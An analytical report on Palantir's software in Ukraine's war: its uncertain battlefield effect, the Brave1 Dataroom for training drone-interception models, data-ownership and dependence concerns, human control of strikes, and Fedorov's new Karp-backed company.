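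Ignatius wrote in December 2022 that with these systems helping brave Ukrainian troops, "the Russians probably cannot win this war". Four and a half years into the invasion, Russia had not won, though it still held a large part of Ukraine and Ignatius never defined winning. Russia seemed to have regained momentum in the spring of 2024, but by August 2026 its advances had slowed almost to a standstill. Ignatius's reasoning has held up less well than his conclusion. He thought Russia had had little success building its own electronic battlefield tools, but it adapted faster than American officials expected and is now developing an equivalent of Delta. The officials and soldiers who explained the slowdown to Méheut and Konovalova credited Ukraine's drones and the Ukrainian software that directs them.

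### Why nobody can isolate the software's effect

The software and the weapons depend on each other, so their effects don't simply add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a brigade with old guns and paper maps destroys 10 depots a month. New software alone raises that to only 12, because the guns can't reach most of what it finds. New rockets alone raise it to only 15, because the crews often don't know where to aim. With both, the brigade destroys 40. It would destroy 25 fewer without the software and 28 fewer without the rockets. Each supplier can honestly claim its number, but the two claims add up to 53 depots, more than the brigade destroyed.

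Ukraine's war effort has relied on many suppliers besides Palantir. Starlink connected units that had no other link to headquarters. Allied intelligence provided locations that commercial satellites could not. Ukraine now makes thousands of drones a day, and they cause the vast majority of casualties, according to Fortune (2026). Most of these capabilities arrived or expanded in the same years as Palantir's software, while Russia kept changing its defences. Karp himself credited Ukraine in May 2026 with building "a whole industry from beginning to end", UNITED24 Media reported.

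Researchers could compare brigades with and without the software, but an army probably gives new tools first to its better units, which would have done better anyway. Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure, since an army can destroy more vehicles each month and still lose ground.

A sudden loss of the software would show its value more clearly. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on 1 February 2026, after Russia had begun fitting terminals to its drones in large numbers. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged soon afterwards that the block was already weakening Russia's ability to target Ukrainian supply lines (ISW). Because Russia lost Starlink almost overnight while the rest of its army stayed much the same, observers could begin to see how much Starlink had contributed. Ukraine is not known to have lost Palantir's software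 in the same way.

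## Ukraine as a testing ground for military AI

When Bergengruen called Ukraine an "AI war lab" in February 2024, Ukrainian officials had been promoting the idea for more than a year. "Testing ground" can mean that a company tries a product in combat, improves it with what it learns there, or advertises it as proven. A drone maker that goes home after Russian jammers bring down its aircraft at the front has run a trial but improved nothing. A company can also advertise its software as "used in Ukraine" when a single brigade has installed it and never opened it.

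### What Palantir tried, improved and advertised

Palantir's own people say it tried things out in Ukraine. Karp told Bergengruen that the company could do things on the battlefield that it "could not do in a domestic context". Vic, an engineer who worked in Kyiv under that pseudonym, compared the job to a start-up where people see "what we can do with two old cameras and a drone flying around". This sounds more like tinkering than a scientific test, which would need a measure of success fixed in advance. Tinkering probably suited an army that needed something working within days.

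Palantir's software can improve when engineers rewrite it after users complain, or when its models train on new data. The evidence for rewriting is better. Palantir hired Ukrainian engineers from the summer of 2022 to adapt its software to the war. In May 2026 Karp told UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, that Ukrainians were "excavating things we built, making them much more useful", and then showing the world how they work in government and business. If he meant this literally, Palantir has used lessons from the front in products it sells elsewhere. The head of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, told Bergengruen that Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better". The evidence for retraining still comes mostly from Palantir itself.

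Advertising is easier to document because it is public. Deborah Fairlamb, whose fund invests in Ukrainian start-ups, told Bergengruen that nobody at a recent European defence conference would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. A Gotham demonstration video on Palantir's website briefly shows a Ukrainian battlefield with what may be an AI-detected target. The Insider's *General AI* could not establish whether the footage shows real use by Ukraine's forces or only a visualization.

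Some customers and governments took an interest. In January 2024 the White House hosted Palantir and other defence companies to discuss technology used against Russia, and Israel's defence ministry agreed a deal with Palantir for "war-related missions". Palantir's executives were surprised that the Israelis would publicize it. Palantir's work in Ukraine may have helped it win the deal, but Israel was at war with Hamas and had its own reasons to buy. After his May 2026 trip to Kyiv, Karp criticized Germany in an interview for its reluctance to give Palantir military contracts, according to Harici's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp criticizes Germany over reluctance to award military contracts*.

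### How Ukraine promoted itself

Ukrainian officials wanted this role. "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab," Fedorov told Bergengruen. He also called the country "the best test ground for all the newest tech".

At first the government accepted any help it was offered, and Fedorov's deputy, Alex Bornyakov, remembered the period as "chaos". By the summer of 2022, officials wanted a technology industry that could help win the war and support the economy afterwards, as Israel's had done. That July, they tried out a new message at a recovery conference in Lugano, Switzerland, which Bornyakov put as "The best way to help Ukraine is to invest in Ukraine." They expanded tax breaks for defence companies and sent trade missions to cities from San Francisco to Dubai.

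By early 2023, Fedorov and Bornyakov had more offers than they could handle. They launched Brave1, a platform where companies and ordinary Ukrainians pitch defence products. It had received more than 1,145 submissions by the time of Bergengruen's article, and Fedorov's office said that hundreds were being tested on the battlefield.

With so many companies applying, Ukrainian officials became much more selective about which ones could refine their products at the front, and they tried to keep valuable battlefield data for Ukraine's own industry. As he left a meeting in Kyiv, a senior Palantir executive noticed that the Ukrainians now seemed to be saying "you're lucky to be here".

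### Inside the Brave1 Dataroom

The Dataroom, which opened in January 2026, reflects that stronger position. Palantir supplies the software, but only Ukrainian companies may train models there. Its first purpose is to stop Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that, according to Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, Russia could produce more than 400 of these drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. Interceptor drones already work well against Shaheds, but officials want interceptors that can find and destroy targets by themselves during mass attacks.

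The process has four steps:

1. Service members collect images and thermal recordings of aerial targets. The recordings cover different weather, times of day and sensors, according to DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data*.
2. Palantir's platform combines the data, converts it to a common format and anonymizes it, according to dev.ua.
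3. A Ukrainian defence company applies for access and goes through a security check.
4. The company trains its own model on the data, then tests and validates it.

*Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists what companies can build, from models that detect and classify targets to algorithms that carry out interceptions. For example, a company might train a detector on clear daytime recordings and find in validation that it mistakes large birds for Shaheds at dusk. The company can then fix the fault before anyone launches an interceptor at a bird.

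In May 2026 Fedorov said that more than 100 companies were training more than 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets, according to *Ukraine and Palantir Technologies are implementing AI in war, Fedorov says*. These figures do not show how many of the models are used on interceptors or how often those interceptors hit their targets.

Ukraine's air force raised its interception rate for Shaheds from 83% to 91% in six months, according to The Insider. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted around 27,000 Shahed-type drones over the winter. About 4,600 would get through at the lower rate, about 2,400 at the higher rate, and 1,350 at the ministry's target of 95%. The Dataroom may have contributed to the gain, but Ukraine was also rapidly expanding its use of interceptor drones, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models.

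Ukraine has two other data schemes that are easy to confuse with the Dataroom. According to a report on LexisNexis, Fedorov offered in March 2026 to work with foreign partners to train models on combat data, which he said included "millions of annotated images". Avengers Labs, which the defence ministry's own innovation centre runs, has around 5 million annotated frames, mostly from Delta, and covers tanks, artillery and individual soldiers as well as drones. The ministry said in August 2026 that Ukrainian companies had gained access to it. Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models* raises the possibility of also using the Dataroom to share tested algorithms with allies.

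### Who may learn from the data

EconoTimes found that the government's releases do not say whether Palantir can access the Dataroom's data, keep it or use it elsewhere. Palantir's software must process the recordings to prepare them, but that does not show whether its staff can see them. Palantir wrote in a 2020 blog post that it and its staff "do not and cannot reuse or transfer our clients' data". This is a general policy and predates the Dataroom by more than five years.

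Even if Palantir follows that policy strictly, it can learn a lot. An engineer who works out in Kyiv how to match thermal video with radar can do it faster for the next customer without keeping any of the images. The policy covers data but leaves open who benefits from such know-how.

After meeting Karp in May 2026, Fedorov called the cooperation "win-win" because partners could train "their AI models on real data from a modern war", according to The Insider. If Palantir is one of those partners, the remark would be the best public evidence that it trains on Ukrainian data. But the remark closely resembles his offer to allies in March, so he may have meant them rather than Palantir.

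Valerii Markus, a soldier and popular blogger, asked that same month who now held the rights to the data and whether Ukraine had handed over a strategic asset just for free use of a program. He complained that Ukrainians were "paying with blood for data that someone else can convert into capitalization", according to dev.ua's *I see a disturbing picture*. Markus admitted he didn't have all the information, and his premise that Palantir received the data goes beyond what the government has announced. His questions are reasonable, and the government could answer most of them by publishing the terms, without revealing anything about the front.

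Another concern is that the US government could gain access to Ukraine's data. In December 2025 it emerged that Switzerland's army had dropped Palantir's software after an audit found that data could leak to American authorities (Lunden, 2026, *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI “Dataroom”*). According to dev.ua, the Swiss concluded that hosting the data in Switzerland would not remove the risk, because US laws such as the CLOUD Act can oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Palantir told Lunden there was "no truth to it whatsoever" and that customers keep full control of their data. The risk probably matters less to Ukraine while American and Ukrainian officers share intelligence than it would if the two governments fell out.

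### Dependence on the company

Rita Konaev, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bergengruen that most companies in Ukraine said they supported US national-security goals, but asked what happens when they don't.

*Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains why relying on a company like Palantir differs from buying weapons. An army that owns a howitzer can keep firing it after a quarrel with the manufacturer, at least until it needs parts. A company like Palantir keeps control of its software after delivery, and its market value depends partly on how successful it appears in war. Its interests can therefore diverge from those of the country using the software. Politics could push them further apart. In November 2026 Palantir's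 head for the UK and Europe said that backing Ukraine had become controversial in the United States, according to *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash* (Mukhina, 2026).

Bienvenue and colleagues accept that Ukraine has kept control of Delta, its most widely used system, and credit Delta with preserving some of the country's sovereignty. If Palantir left, frontline units would still have their maps and could still exchange targets. But HUR would need another way to plan drone routes, and companies using the Dataroom would have to move their work, perhaps to Avengers Labs. According to dev.ua, the German military's cyber centre has warned that countries can lose control of AI models they develop in a foreign vendor's environment. The Dataroom is such an environment.

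Karp also appeals to survival, telling UNITED24 Media that the world order is too weak to protect a country that lacks the means to defend itself. That was a strong reason to accept Palantir's help in June 2022, when Russian forces held large parts of the country and few companies were offering to come, but it is a weaker reason to leave the terms unpublished in 2026, now that Ukraine has its own software and a choice of suppliers.

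### Accountability and human control

Bienvenue and colleagues also argue that "opaque corporate algorithms" increasingly influence decisions about civilian deaths without direct state oversight. They question whether officers can judge the systems that companies market to them. Their argument concerns who could find out if Palantir's software had contributed to civilian deaths in Ukraine, and they do not identify a strike where it did.

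Palantir CEO Alex Karp says people stay in charge, and told UNITED24 Media that a battlefield system must let them "pull the plug" up to the last moment. Being able to stop a strike is a weaker safeguard than having to approve it, because a strike that needs no approval goes ahead even if the officer is busy or the radio link is down. His remark doesn't show which arrangement Ukrainian units use.

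The Dataroom's aims seem to conflict with Karp's assurance. Ukraine's digital ministry said it would speed up systems that detect and intercept Russian assets "without human intervention", according to Hubina (2026), in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*. The conflict may be small for now, because a Shahed has no crew and intercepting one mainly endangers people on the ground below. The Dataroom's models also belong to Ukrainian companies, while Karp was presumably describing Palantir's software. But Fedorov plans to extend the Dataroom to other uses of autonomy, and according to The Insider he has called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapon". Being able to stop an attack will matter much more if such systems start choosing targets with people in them.

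### Profit, and the spread to other wars

Palantir has prospered since it began supplying Ukraine free of charge. Its revenue grew 93% in a year, and its market value passed $440 billion, according to Defense News. About half of its revenue comes from US government contracts, and there are no public figures for how much of the growth came from its work in Ukraine. Bergengruen judged in 2024 that Palantir's campaign to repair its image seemed to be working. But the company now faces criticism in Europe over its support for Israel, as well as the controversy in America over Ukraine.

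Zelensky holds that both sides gain. The President of Ukraine's notice of the May 2026 meeting describes areas in which Ukraine and Palantir "can be useful to one another". Fedorov was more enthusiastic in June, calling the software an "IT weapon" that Russia lacks, according to dev.ua's *Mikhail Fedorov about Palantir*. Neither explains how Ukraine set the price of its data.

Konaev also worried that the tools would spread, and called the prospects for proliferation "crazy". The US military used the Maven Smart System to help plan more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days in its war against Iran, according to dev.ua. The war in Ukraine only partly explains this use, since Project Maven predates the Russian invasion and the Pentagon would probably have used the system anyway. Ukrainian officials regard some spread as a goal. The defence ministry says that it and Palantir may develop products to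 strengthen the security of "Ukraine and other countries". Those countries may have different rules about whom to strike, and a product's record in Ukraine is a poor guide to how they will use it.

### Fedorov's company

Fedorov, who had promoted Ukraine as a laboratory since 2022, became defence minister in January 2026. Zelensky dismissed him on 15 July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*. Weeks of protests demanding his return followed. Fedorov said Karp had called to propose that they "do something together" and that he had asked Karp to discuss it later.

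Fedorov and Karp met at Palantir's Washington office on 31 August. The next day Fedorov announced a defence technology company with Karp as its top investor, Ivanyshyn reported in *Ukraine's former Defense Minister Fedorov to open defense tech company*. Karp said the company would bring Ukrainian "acumen about the art of war, as a product to allied countries". It is unclear whether Palantir itself has invested.

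This sequence does not show that Fedorov favoured Palantir while in office. The company was working with several ministries long before he took over the defence ministry, and Fedorov says Karp made the proposal after the dismissal. The announcement also contains no evidence that he took combat data with him. But because he was the main official source on Palantir's military work and is now in business with its chief executive, his past praise of the company needs corroboration from people with no stake in it.

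According to Gonzalez (2026) in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm*, the new company also risks alienating Ukraine's European backers, because Fedorov would probably share his expertise with American companies instead of European ones. Fedorov has said that he will also advise Italy's defence ministry, so Europe may still get some of that expertise.
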